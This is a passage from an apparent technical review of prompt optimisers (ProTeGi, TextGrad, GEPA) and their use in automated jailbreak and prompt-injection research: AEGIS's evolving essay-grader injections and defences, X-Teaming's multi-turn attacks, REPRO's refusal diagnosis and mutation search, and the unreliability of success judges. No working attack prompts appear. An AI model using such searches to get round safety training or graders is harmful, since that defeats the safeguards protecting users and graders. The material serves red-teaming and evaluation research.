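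In Pryzant and colleagues' method, each round runs a prompt on 64 labelled examples and collects the ones it gets wrong. A language model looks at these errors in groups of four and gives four reasons why the prompt might have caused them. Each reason is one gradient, and the model edits the prompt once for each, then writes two paraphrases of every edit. The method keeps the sign convention of gradient descent, in which the gradient describes what makes the prompt worse and the edit goes the opposite way. In TextGrad, the criticism itself explains how to improve the prompt. In both systems the model decides how large an edit to make.

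This produces far more prompts than the program can test thoroughly, so ProTeGi narrows them down in two ways. Its beam search carries the best four prompts into the next round and samples up to eight successors of each. It then treats the choice among these candidates, up to 32 in all, as a bandit problem, testing each on a few examples and using the remaining tests mainly on the promising ones. The best rules for allocating tests were forms of the upper confidence bound, which GPTFuzzer also started from.

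Both additions helped. On jailbreak detection, the full method scored 0.85 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises missed cases and false alarms. It scored 0.82 when the search followed only one prompt at a time and 0.80 when it generated all its candidates in a single round. It scored 0.77 when it spread the tests evenly over the candidates.

The most informative test of the gradient idea compares ProTeGi with a search that paraphrased prompts without criticising them and produced the same number of candidates. ProTeGi beat this search by an average of 3.9% and the original handwritten prompts by 15.3%. Criticism therefore gave ProTeGi some useful direction, but paraphrasing and selection alone would have achieved most of the improvement.

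Performance peaked after about three rounds on all four tasks, and Pryzant and colleagues suspect that the search then began to overfit its training examples or got stuck. Some of the criticism was also bad. In one case it focused on the subject of a single misclassified message, and the rewritten prompt had the model look for messages about that subject instead of jailbreaks.

### TextGrad: criticism passed back through a chain

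ProTeGi improves one prompt for one model call. Many applications use several calls in a row, where one might write a search query, another summarise the results and a third answer the user. If the answer is wrong, any of these calls may be at fault. TextGrad, which *Nature* published in 2025, applies the chain-rule step repeatedly, turning criticism of the final answer into criticism of the summary, then of the query, then of the prompt that produced the query. If several later steps use the same piece of text, TextGrad collects criticism of it from all of them. A system with *n* links needs at most *n* extra model calls per round to write the criticism.

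Other parts of the analogy are looser. Numerical training often averages the gradients from a batch of examples, whereas TextGrad joins the criticisms together and gives the model all of them. TextGrad can also show the model earlier versions of the prompt, as a substitute for momentum, which keeps a numerical search moving in a consistent direction. *Introducing MAPO* (2024) similarly added a history of past gradients to ProTeGi. It also drew its criticism from examples the prompt had got right, and needed fewer gradients per round.

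Yuksekgonul and colleagues distinguish between improving one answer and improving a prompt that must work on many questions. The same distinction applies to attacks, since AutoDAN searches for a separate prompt for each request, while a GPTFuzzer template is meant to work for many requests.

In TextGrad's main prompt experiments, GPT-4o criticised prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5 over 12 rounds, using three examples per round. Accuracy rose from 78% to 92% on a counting task and from 73% to 81% on school mathematics. The mathematics result only matched that of an existing method, which searched for good worked examples to put in the prompt and used no criticism. TextGrad also accepted a new prompt only if it scored better on a separate set of questions, so selection contributed to the gains here too.

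### GEPA: criticism joined to evolution

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written criticism with evolutionary selection. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool of prompts. In each iteration it picks one, runs it on a few tasks and logs the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the score and any text from the scoring process, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads this log and revises the prompt. If the revision does better than the original on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

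The evolutionary part is choosing which prompt to revise next. Suppose prompt A scores 9, 2 and 3 on three test cases, B scores 5, 8 and 4, and C scores 6, 6 and 6. C has the best average, so a greedy search would revise only C. GEPA keeps all three, because each is the best on one case, and is equally likely to pick any of them. It would be twice as likely to pick a prompt that led on two cases as one that led on one, and it never picks a prompt that leads on none. The pool works rather like Rainbow Teaming's archive, except that prompts qualify by their scores on the test cases, so nobody has to define categories.

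Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this rule mattered by changing it while keeping the same kind of criticism and the rest of the system. Across four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, GEPA's rule, which keeps a varied set of prompts to revise, raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the best prompt, much as TextGrad does, raised it by 6.1 points, and a beam search like ProTeGi's raised it by 5.1.

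GEPA can also use crossover, which merges two lines of descent that have improved different parts of a system. Over six tasks, merging raised the score by 1.1 points with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it by 2.5 points with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that they merged too early with Qwen3 8B, before the lines of descent had diverged enough.

### Turning the objective round

All three methods were built for benign tasks, but nothing in the procedure requires a benign goal. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by reversing GEPA's reward, so that it searched for an instruction that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, without contradicting the task or leaving out anything needed to solve it. The winning instruction had irrelevant trivia scattered among the ordinary directions. Accuracy on 30 new problems fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the failed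 replies ended with a placeholder copied from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. The search had found a real weakness in following a format, but perhaps not one in mathematics.

Attacking safety training reverses the reward and can also make written criticism less reliable and harder to obtain. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, but a jailbreak search usually depends on a judge's assessment, and any error in that assessment affects both the score and the criticism. The target's replies can also be less informative than a compiler error, which identifies the faulty line. If the target refuses every candidate in identical words, the critic has little evidence of what to change. A safety-trained attacker model may also refuse to write the criticism.

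*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru et al., EACL Student Research Workshop, 2026) tested how well general-purpose prompt optimisers work as attack tools. It used GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA, three optimisers from the widely used programming library DSPy. The training set was 150 harmful questions, half from each of two public safety tests. The optimisers left the questions unchanged and rewrote the system prompt, starting from a single line that told the model to answer. GPT-5.1 scored each reply for danger from 0 to 1.

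The average scores were as follows.

| Target model | No optimiser | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

Every optimiser raised the score of every model, and Qwen 3 8B's rose from 0.09 to 0.79. Testing Qwen only with the starting prompt and a fixed list of questions would have made it look fairly safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose least, but it started at 0.645 and had less room to increase.

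The table is much weaker evidence for which optimiser is best. Shamsi and colleagues write that SIMBA came first for every model, followed by GEPA and then MIPROv2. The table confirms SIMBA's lead, but MIPROv2 beat GEPA on both Llama and Qwen. The three optimisers also ran with different settings, and GEPA used its lightest. MIPROv2 chooses instructions and examples by statistical search, without textual gradients, so its large gain on Qwen suggests that written criticism is not essential to this kind of attack.

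Another limitation is that the attacker controls the system prompt, which a company building on a model can do but an ordinary chatbot user cannot. GPT-5.1 assigned both the scores that the search maximised and the final scores, so some of the increase may reflect quirks of the judge. The team checked only 25 of GPT-5.1's scores by hand and used one random seed. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the final scores come from questions not used in the optimisation.

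### AEGIS: attack and defence in turn

The targets in those tests did not change. In *AEGIS*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) at National Taiwan University used textual gradients to improve an attack and a defence against each other. They worked on a system in which a language model grades students' essays. In an earlier course, some students hid prompt injections in their essays to get full marks. The defence is a prompt that tells a model to detect such text.

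The system alternates between revising the attack and the defence. The attacker model first revises its injections against the best current defence, keeping a pool of the strongest. The system then holds the best injection constant and revises the defence prompt against it in the same way. The main experiment ran for eight of these cycles and used GPT-4.1 Mini throughout.

An injection has to do two things: raise the grade and escape detection. Liu, Hsu and colleagues measure the first as a share of the greatest possible increase:

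Δ*S* = (*S*_attacked − *S*_benign) / (*S*_max − *S*_benign),

where *S*_benign is the essay's grade without the injection, *S*_attacked its grade with the injection and *S*_max the top grade. If the essay already has the top grade, Δ*S* is zero. An essay that rises from 6 to 9 on a ten-point scale has gained three of the four points available, so Δ*S* = 3/4 = 0.75. Dividing by the points available makes a rise from 8 to 9 count for more than a rise from 1 to 2 (0.5 against about 0.11), on the view that marks near the top are harder to gain.

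The fitness of an injection combines this with its attack success rate (ASR), which here means the share of attempts that escape detection:

attack score = *w*₁ · ASR^*a* + *w*₂ · Δ*S*^*b*.

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the importance of each part. The powers *a* and *b* control where in the range improvements count most, with a power above 1 giving more credit for gains near the top. In the experiments, both weights were 0.5 and both powers were 1. If the injection in the example escapes detection 40% of the time, its score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.2 + 0.375 = 0.575.

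Because the formula adds the two parts, success at one can make up for complete failure at the other. Before any optimisation, the injections escaped detection 97% of the time, since text that does nothing is easy to overlook, but they produced only 1% of the possible increase in grade. They would score 0.49 despite being almost useless. Multiplying the two parts would have given about 0.01.

AEGIS adds two features to ProTeGi's method of criticism. First, it writes a separate criticism for each goal. An attack gets one criticism about detection and another about the grade, while a defence gets one about missed injections and another about honest essays it wrongly flagged. Criticism that addressed only one of these goals could easily give advice that defeats the other. Second, AEGIS gives the model a buffer of past criticism before it writes more, so that it doesn't keep repeating the same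 advice.

The training set was 50 harmless essays written by a GPT model. The test set was real student work, with 143 essays containing injections that had received full marks undetected and 100 honest essays. The results are averages over three runs.

| Defence | Injections detected | Honest essays passed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 Guard, a safety classifier | 61% | 81% |
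| Handwritten detection prompt | 64% | 91% |
| AEGIS after four cycles | 76% | 88% |
| AEGIS after eight cycles | 84% | 89% |

The evolved prompt caught 20 percentage points more of the injections than the handwritten one and wrongly flagged two more honest essays in every hundred. Even so, a university could not safely act on its results alone. If 50 of 1,000 essays contained injections, the prompt would catch about 42 of them and wrongly flag about 105 honest essays.

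Most of the defence's improvement came early, with detection of the student injections rising from 8% before optimisation to 75% after two cycles. The attacks also improved quickly, and by the sixth cycle they obtained full marks without detection every time. But the team tested these attacks against the handwritten defence, and tested the evolved defence on old student essays. They do not report how a new attack search would perform against the finished defence, the test that exposed the limits of Rainbow Teaming's retrained model.

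Removing the buffer slowed learning and reduced detection by about 5%, and using only one route of criticism reduced it by more than 10%. A defence trained against a fixed set of attacks overfitted to them and did worse on new ones, which supports evolving both the attacks and the defence.

How well the finished prompts worked depended heavily on the model that ran them. The prompt that the team evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini detected 98% of the injections on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 39% on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15% on GPT-4.1 Nano. When the team ran the whole procedure on Flash-Lite, detection reached 89% after four cycles, so that model could do the task but needed different instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano reached only 34% even with its own evolved prompt.

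### X-Teaming: revision during a conversation

The attacks described so far consist of a single piece of text. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) applies TextGrad to attacks that run over several turns of conversation, where each message depends on the replies before it. A planner model drafts varied outlines for conversations that approach the objective in stages. The attacker model writes the messages, and a judge scores each reply from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, the score an attack needs to count as successful.

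If the score rises or stays level, the conversation moves to the next stage. If it falls, TextGrad generates a criticism of the latest message from the judge's score and explanation, and the program tries a revised version, up to four times. If no revision restores the score, the program keeps the best attempt and continues. If the whole conversation fails, it can start again from another outline.

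*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that breaks attacks of this kind into components, treats the outlines separately from the later messages. Experiments by Rahman and colleagues show why that is useful. With ten outlines per request and no TextGrad, X-Teaming succeeded on 70.7% of the test requests. Allowing one revision raised this to 92.7%, and two raised it to 97.6%. Using 40 outlines without TextGrad also gave 97.6%, so more varied starting points could replace the criticism entirely, though this meant running more conversations.

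With three or four revisions allowed, the success rate fell to 90.2%. These percentages all fit a test set of 41 requests. If that was its size, the fall is three requests and could easily be chance, while the gain from the first revision is nine requests and is harder to attribute to chance. Revisions count towards the limit of seven turns per conversation, so TextGrad did not simply send more messages. However, the team did not test a version that retried the turn without any criticism, so some of the gain may have come from retrying alone.

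In the main tests, X-Teaming succeeded on 94% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and 98% of those to DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since replaced both. GPT-4o also served as the judge and agreed with HarmBench's own classifier on 84.5% of replies. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which adapted X-Teaming for a later comparison, notes that the original tests mainly used models with little or no added protection.

### Criticism compared with evolution

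An evolutionary search needs only one number per query. A ten-point score carries at most about 3.3 bits, and much less if nearly every candidate scores 1. A critic can use the whole reply and the judge's explanation, so it might distinguish an injection the grader detected from one the grader ignored, even if both received the same score. Agrawal and colleagues argue that learning from criticism therefore needs far fewer trials, and GEPA did outperform reinforcement learning with up to 35 times fewer. However, that result doesn't compare criticism with evolution. ProTeGi's modest lead over plain paraphrasing is closer to such a comparison, but it comes from classification tasks.

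Criticism is less good at maintaining variety. An evolutionary archive can reward difference directly, but with criticism each rewrite descends from the last, and a model shown similar failures is likely to give similar advice. In one run by Agrawal and colleagues that always revised the best prompt, the search made a single improvement and then used up its budget on failed attempts at another. AEGIS needed its buffer for much the same reason. X-Teaming's outlines had an average difference in meaning of 0.70, compared with 0.28 for the strongest earlier multi-turn method, but this variety came from the planner.

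TextGrad makes five calls to test and revise one prompt: one to the target, one to the judge, two for criticism and one for the rewrite. A simple evolutionary step makes three, one each to the mutator, the target and the judge. Both methods call the target only once. If the target is expensive, limits the number of queries or blocks suspicious accounts, TextGrad's extra calls are worth making as long as they reduce the number of attempts. If the target is a small model on the tester's own computer, it may be better to try more candidates.

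When a prompt must work on many cases, testing uses most of the model calls. A round of ProTeGi with 32 candidates and 50 tests for each would use 1,600 calls, not counting those for criticism. Pryzant and colleagues report that a run could take over an hour even with a small budget. GEPA likewise used most of its trial runs for validation.

Both approaches depend on the attacker model. An evolutionary search can tolerate a poor mutator to some extent, because selection discards bad changes and the search needs only an occasional good one. A textual-gradient search that follows a single line of revisions needs a model that can identify why a prompt failed and revise it accordingly. Pryzant and colleagues obtained an F1 score of 0.55 on jailbreak detection with GPT-3 and 0.88 with GPT-4, but each model also did the classifying, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from better criticism.

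Hybrid methods use criticism to propose changes and keep the best ones through evolutionary selection. ProTeGi was already partly a hybrid, since it added random paraphrases to its edits and kept several prompts at a time. AEGIS retains a pool of strong attacks, and GEPA adds parent selection and crossover. Liu, Hsu and colleagues describe Survival of the Safest, a 2024 method that alternates ordinary mutations with feedback-guided ones and selects prompts for both accuracy and safety. *REPRO* (2026) applies the combination to red-teaming, using an analysis of failed attacks to guide the evolutionary search.

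## Feedback logs and the threshold that ends the search

Evolutionary and textual-gradient optimisation both use a feedback log to guide the choice of what to try next, and both stop at a qualification threshold. The log and the threshold depend on the judge's scores, so the judge's mistakes can misdirect a search or end it on an attack prompt that failed.

### What a feedback log holds

A full entry contains the candidate, the target's reply, the judge's score, a diagnosis of what went wrong and a note of the kinds of change already tried. In the pineapple example, the diagnosis would be that a description satisfies the prompt, and the note might be that four earlier candidates also asked for descriptions.

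The simplest way to use the log is to show the attacker model the raw replies, as PAIR and TAP do. This keeps all the evidence, but the attacker model has to infer why each attempt failed, and its input grows with every round.

A second model call can instead turn the replies into a written summary, like GEPA's reflections or the criticism in AEGIS's buffer. Summaries are short and can draw on many attempts, but if a summary is wrong, the attacker model no longer has the reply that would have shown the mistake.

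The program can also record which kinds of change have worked and use those more often. This suits a weak attacker model because it doesn't require the model to interpret the replies, but the counts are unreliable until the search has made many attempts.

The reliability of success statistics also depends on how many times each attack is tried. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had GPT-4o write 384 attacks on a simulated application and ran each one 50 times. They then chose pairs of attacks that were similar in meaning but had very different success rates, and gave them to a model that wrote an addition to the attack generator's instructions. The revised generator's attacks succeeded more often. The improvement was smaller when the team chose pairs by whether each attack had worked on a single try, as expected from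 such a noisy measurement.

### REPRO: a search built around its log

Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed of King Fahd University in Saudi Arabia published *REPRO* in October 2026. It uses its log more heavily than the systems described so far. Its attacker model is a compressed version of Mistral 7B that runs on one consumer graphics card. Alotaibi and Ahmed wanted the intelligence to come from the algorithm, so that a small model would be enough.

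For each harmful request, the search runs as follows.

1. The attacker model writes 24 variations on a single seed prompt. If earlier searches have succeeded, up to eight of the 24 places go to old successes from a cache.
2. The program sends the candidates to the target, and a small open model, Qwen3 8B, judges whether each reply complies. The search ends if it accepts one.
3. Otherwise, the program diagnoses the failures and updates its statistics.
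4. The attacker model mutates the best candidates and combines them by crossover.
5. The attacker model then criticises its own new candidates, and discards or repairs the weak ones before they cost a query.
6. The three best old candidates survive, 21 new ones go to the target, and the cycle repeats.

A search therefore costs 24 queries plus 21 for every further round. The longest on record took 5,589 queries.

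Because the judge's verdict is only yes or no, REPRO ranks failed attempts by giving them a small bonus for signs of progress, such as some useful content or a weak refusal.

The program diagnoses each refusal as one of six types: ethical objection, safety warning, claim of inability, deflection to another subject, flat refusal or sign of confusion. Each type has a ranked list of changes to try. For every request, the log records which types of refusal have occurred, which changes the search has tried and how often each has worked. When a change fails, the program moves to the next on the list, so it doesn't keep trying the same one. A stock refusal provides little information for the diagnosis, as it does for written criticism.

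### Choosing the next change by Thompson sampling

REPRO started with a library of 37 handwritten kinds of change. The attacker model adds a new one whenever the diagnosis requires a kind that the library lacks, and there are now 58. Choosing among them is a bandit problem, like those in GPTFuzzer and ProTeGi. REPRO uses an adaptation of Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with a probability roughly equal to its chance of being the best.

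*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) gives the standard rule for choosing among options that either succeed or fail. Each option has a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate from 0 to 1 is. Two numbers set the curve's shape, and both start at 1, which makes every success rate equally plausible. A success adds 1 to the first number and a failure adds 1 to the second. To choose, the program draws a random value from each option's curve and takes the option with the highest value.

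Suppose the pineapple search can either rephrase a candidate or shorten it. Rephrasing has worked in 6 of 10 trials, so its curve is Beta(7, 5), with an average of 7/12, or 0.58. Shortening is untried, so its curve is still Beta(1, 1), with an average of 0.5. A rule that always took the higher average would never try shortening. Thompson sampling might draw 0.55 for rephrasing and 0.71 for shortening, and so choose shortening. Shortening has a 5/12 chance, or about 42%, of drawing the higher value. That chance would drop to 19% if its first trial failed, and to 10% if its second failed too. If its first trial worked, the chance would rise to 64%.

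Thompson sampling wastes few attempts on options that are almost certainly worse. In a three-option example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), it would choose one option 82% of the time, another 18% and the third practically never.

REPRO's version doesn't draw random samples from the curves. It scores each change by its past success, taken as the curve's average (weight 0.4), its fit with the latest diagnosis (0.4), and a bonus for changes it has rarely tried (0.2), then converts the scores into probabilities. The proofs that limit how much Thompson sampling loses while it learns assume that each option's success rate stays fixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that this isn't true here, because the candidates being changed differ from round to round.

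### What REPRO achieved

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested REPRO on 36 target models from 11 families, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1. According to its own judge, REPRO succeeded on all 50 requests for every model. The requests came from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG. REPRO also succeeded on every request in two larger sets, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, which the team tried on fewer models.

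The median search took 24 queries across the 211 searches with surviving query logs, which cover five of the models. The first batch is also usually 24 queries, so more than half of these searches ended before any evolution took place. In most runs that batch included past successes from the cache, so the median reflects how well known attacks work more than how quickly the search finds new ones. A few very long searches raised the mean to 161 queries. For 50 JailbreakBench requests to GPT-4o Mini, the median was 66 queries and the mean 411. Those searches appear to come from the ablation, which ran without the cache, so they are probably a better guide to how many queries a search needs when it starts without known attacks.

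The ablation removed one component at a time, with a limit of 100 rounds. The percentages are shares of 50 requests.

| Version | GPT-4o Mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 98% |
| No diagnosis of failures | 100% | 94% |
| No crossover | 90% | 90% |
| Random choice of change | 88% | 90% |
| No elitism | 90% | 94% |

Crossover and the informed choice of changes seem to help on both targets, but the evidence is weak. Each version ran only once, and no single comparison was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that they would have needed 93 to 140 requests to detect differences of this size reliably. A test of all five versions together found a difference on GPT-4o Mini but not on Llama.

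The experiment also can't show that Thompson sampling was useful, because the version with random choice lost the success counts, the match with the diagnosis and the bonus for rarely tried changes all at once. Diagnosing failures, the most distinctive part of REPRO's log, made no measurable difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that it may matter more in searches longer than 100 rounds, which they did not test.

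The 100% success rate also has two caveats. The same judge guides the search and scores the result, and the search stops when that judge accepts a reply. If the judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt, the program records a success and never returns to that request. The result therefore shows that REPRO eventually satisfied its judge every time, but some of the accepted attempts may have failed.

### Where to set the threshold

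If a judge returns only a verdict, the threshold is part of its instructions. If it returns a score, the tester has to choose the threshold. A careful tester has people label a sample of replies, then checks how many failures each possible threshold would count as successes and how many successes it would count as failures. Testers can also adopt the threshold published with the judge.

A one-point change in a judge's rating can decide whether an attack counts as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge that gives refusals 0 and rates other replies from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are. It rescales the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses these scoring instructions and counts only scores above 0.5 as successes. A reply rated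 3 on both scales would get 0.5 and fail, but one more point on either would raise its score to 0.625 and it would pass.

In the earlier search for the codeword "velmora", the threshold was 9 and the search stopped after eight queries. With a threshold of 7 it would have stopped after six, on a candidate that extracted only part of the word, and with a threshold of 10 it would have continued past eight. A low threshold raises the success rate and makes the search shorter, but the attacks may be weaker. A high threshold rejects some real successes and makes the search longer, which gives the judge more chances to accept a failure by mistake.

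### How false passes accumulate

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of failed attempts, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. It correctly rejects one failed attempt with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* failed attempts in a row with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of at least one false pass is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Share of failures wrongly accepted (*f*) | 24 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
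|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 21% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 71% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Even a judge that wrongly accepts only one failure in a hundred can produce many false successes over repeated attempts. If a target never complied with any of 50 requests, a search that allowed 24 attempts at each would report about 11 successes, and one that allowed 100 would report about 32. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% per request, the judge could wrongly accept no more than about one failure in 470 with 24 attempts, or one in 1,950 with 100.

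False passes are most likely on the requests the target resists best, because those get the most attempts. With no limit on attempts, a search that stops at the first accepted reply would eventually report complete success even if the target never complied.

Real judges' mistakes are not independent. If a judge makes mistakes on only a few of the requests, fewer requests will be affected than the formula predicts. But a search can also make errors more common. If some kind of useless reply earns high scores, selection will favour prompts that produce it.

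### How often judges are wrong

Early jailbreak papers often counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Souly and colleagues showed in 2024 that this overstates success. One earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but when they tried it, the replies were mostly vague or incoherent. They had five people rate 1,361 replies from four models and compared nine automatic judges with the median human rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48, and PAIR's judge by 0.15. The new StrongREJECT judge and HarmBench's classifier were each off by 0.01.

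Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so a model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. A judge that checks only for refusals will count that answer as a success.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six newer judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92% of replies in the first set and 95% in the second, and wrongly accepted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failures. At the lower error rate, the chance of accepting at least one of 24 independent failures would be 62%. That probably overstates the risk in an ordinary search, because the second set contained no outright refusals, which are the easiest failures to recognise. JADES may also have had an advantage on the first set,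 which its designers created.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,642 human labels, found much worse results. It tested four judges on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right little more than half the time. Changing the threshold could not fix this. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the chance that one judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack. Averaging several judges did not help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

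These figures measure the judges' accuracy only on replies that another automatic judge had already accepted, because people labelled no others. That selection removed the easy cases. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the wrong way round for those counts. The test is still highly relevant to automated search, whose final product is also a set of replies that a judge has accepted. The attack that looked strongest in one comparison, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, came last when the team corrected for false passes.

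REPRO's own check on its judge has a similar problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed had GPT-4 and a larger Mistral model rescore 365 replies, and they write that Qwen3 8B was the strictest of the three. But their table shows that Qwen was the most lenient, accepting 237 replies to Mistral's 223 and GPT-4's 189. The table is more likely to be right, because the team chose a sample in which about 70% of the replies were successes. In the table, GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 replies that Qwen accepted, or 23%. GPT-4 can be wrong too, so this isn't the rate of false passes, but the disagreement is too large to ignore when the claimed success rate is 100%.

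Alotaibi and Ahmed also rescored REPRO's successful attacks with the scoring instructions from JailbreakBench and HarmBench, and every one passed. This is only modestly reassuring, because JailbreakBench's judge was among the weaker ones in Mu's comparison. Its results on the set without refusals imply that it wrongly accepted about 12% of failures.

### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates can support a claim that one attack is stronger than another, or one model safer, only if the rates measure the same thing and do so accurately.

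Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first condition is a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG. The new method generated 392 replies to each request and submitted the highest-scoring one to the judge, whereas GCG got a single reply. An attack with a 1% chance of working each time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. They compare this evaluation to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and three years for the other.

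Repetition can even make an attack method unnecessary. When the team sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies highly random, at least one reply passed for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a somewhat different judge. Some of the 160 requests were not really harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

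Even when two tests use the same judge and the same number of attempts, the judge may treat the models differently. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes the judge accepts and *f* the share of failures it accepts, the expected reported rate for one reply per request is

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, with *a* = 0.5. If the judge has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the first model's replies, it will report 46%. If it has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 on the second model's, it will report 60%. The second model looks less safe, even though the judge's overall accuracy is 80% in both cases.

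Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects the results. They tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests for each model, and scored the replies in three ways. The table gives the average success rate for three of the attacks and for the unmodified requests.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's instructions |
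|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| AutoDAN | 63% | 7% | 37% |
| None | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation ranked best of the eight attacks on two of the three measures and worst on the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies selected from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier scored translation far higher than Qwen did and AutoDAN far lower, so no simple adjustment would convert one judge's results into another's.

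The number and arrangement of attempts also mattered. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request over several rounds beat a fixed story template 64% to 32%. When the team cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the template five attempts instead of one, the template won 66% to 16%.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a headline rate can also understate a model's weaknesses. In its tests of PAIR, the best settings failed on some requests that succeeded with other settings. A developer who fixed only the weaknesses found with the best settings would leave the model vulnerable to those requests.

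### Checking a result after the search

The most direct remedy for REPRO's problem is a final judge that plays no part in the search. A prompt that succeeded only by exploiting the first judge's quirks may then fail. The two judges need to be different in kind, because judges can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges misjudged a reply, the remaining one was right at most 30% of the time.

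Repeated trials show whether a success was a fluke. Freenor and colleagues ran each attack 50 times, which can distinguish a prompt that works once from one that works 40 times. If false passes are independent and occur 1% of the time, a useless prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of passing two fresh trials. Repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. The fresh trials must also be separate from the search, because the attempt that ended the search was selected for passing.

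A fixed query budget makes comparisons fairer, especially if the tester reports success at several budgets and also sends the unmodified requests the same number of times. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times. Every request produced at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and half produced at least one that passed Qwen's check. An attack given 100 attempts per request would have to succeed on more than 50% of the requests to show that its prompts added anything. Two methods with the same query budget can still differ in total computation, since one may call its attacker model many more times.

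Human checking remains the standard for the other remedies, and Nasr and colleagues used it in their study of twelve defences. People can check a sample instead of reading everything, as in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), where three people independently checked some of the judge's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. If people read 60 randomly chosen successes and find no false ones, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the successes are false. The sample should also include replies the judge rejected, to estimate how many real successes it missed.

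With both kinds of error measured, a tester can correct the reported rate by solving the earlier formula for *a*:

*a* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

For the model with a reported rate of 60%, this gives (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. The correction works for tests with one reply per request, but it can't be applied directly to a search that keeps going until something passes, because the judge's errors build up with every attempt. For such a search, people have to check the final successes.

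## Component experiments on what the feedback contributes

A checked success shows that an attack works, but not which part of the search found it. If a program finds a working prompt on its 90th try, feedback may have guided the search, selection may have been mainly responsible by discarding bad candidates, or any 90 varied tries might have been enough. Researchers can separate these explanations by removing or replacing one component at a time, as long as every version of the search gets the same number of queries.

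### Criticism based on wrong answers

In December 2025 Melcer and colleagues published a direct test of the gradient analogy on harmless tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions, criticised the prompts and rewrote them. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (expert-level science), Web of Lies (logic puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (sums with invented operators). Each run updated the prompt ten times, using three training questions per update.

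In the unvalidated runs, every new prompt replaced the old one. In the validated runs, the program wrote three new prompts per update, tested them on 50 separate questions and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt. Each unvalidated setting had 30 runs, and each validated setting had five.

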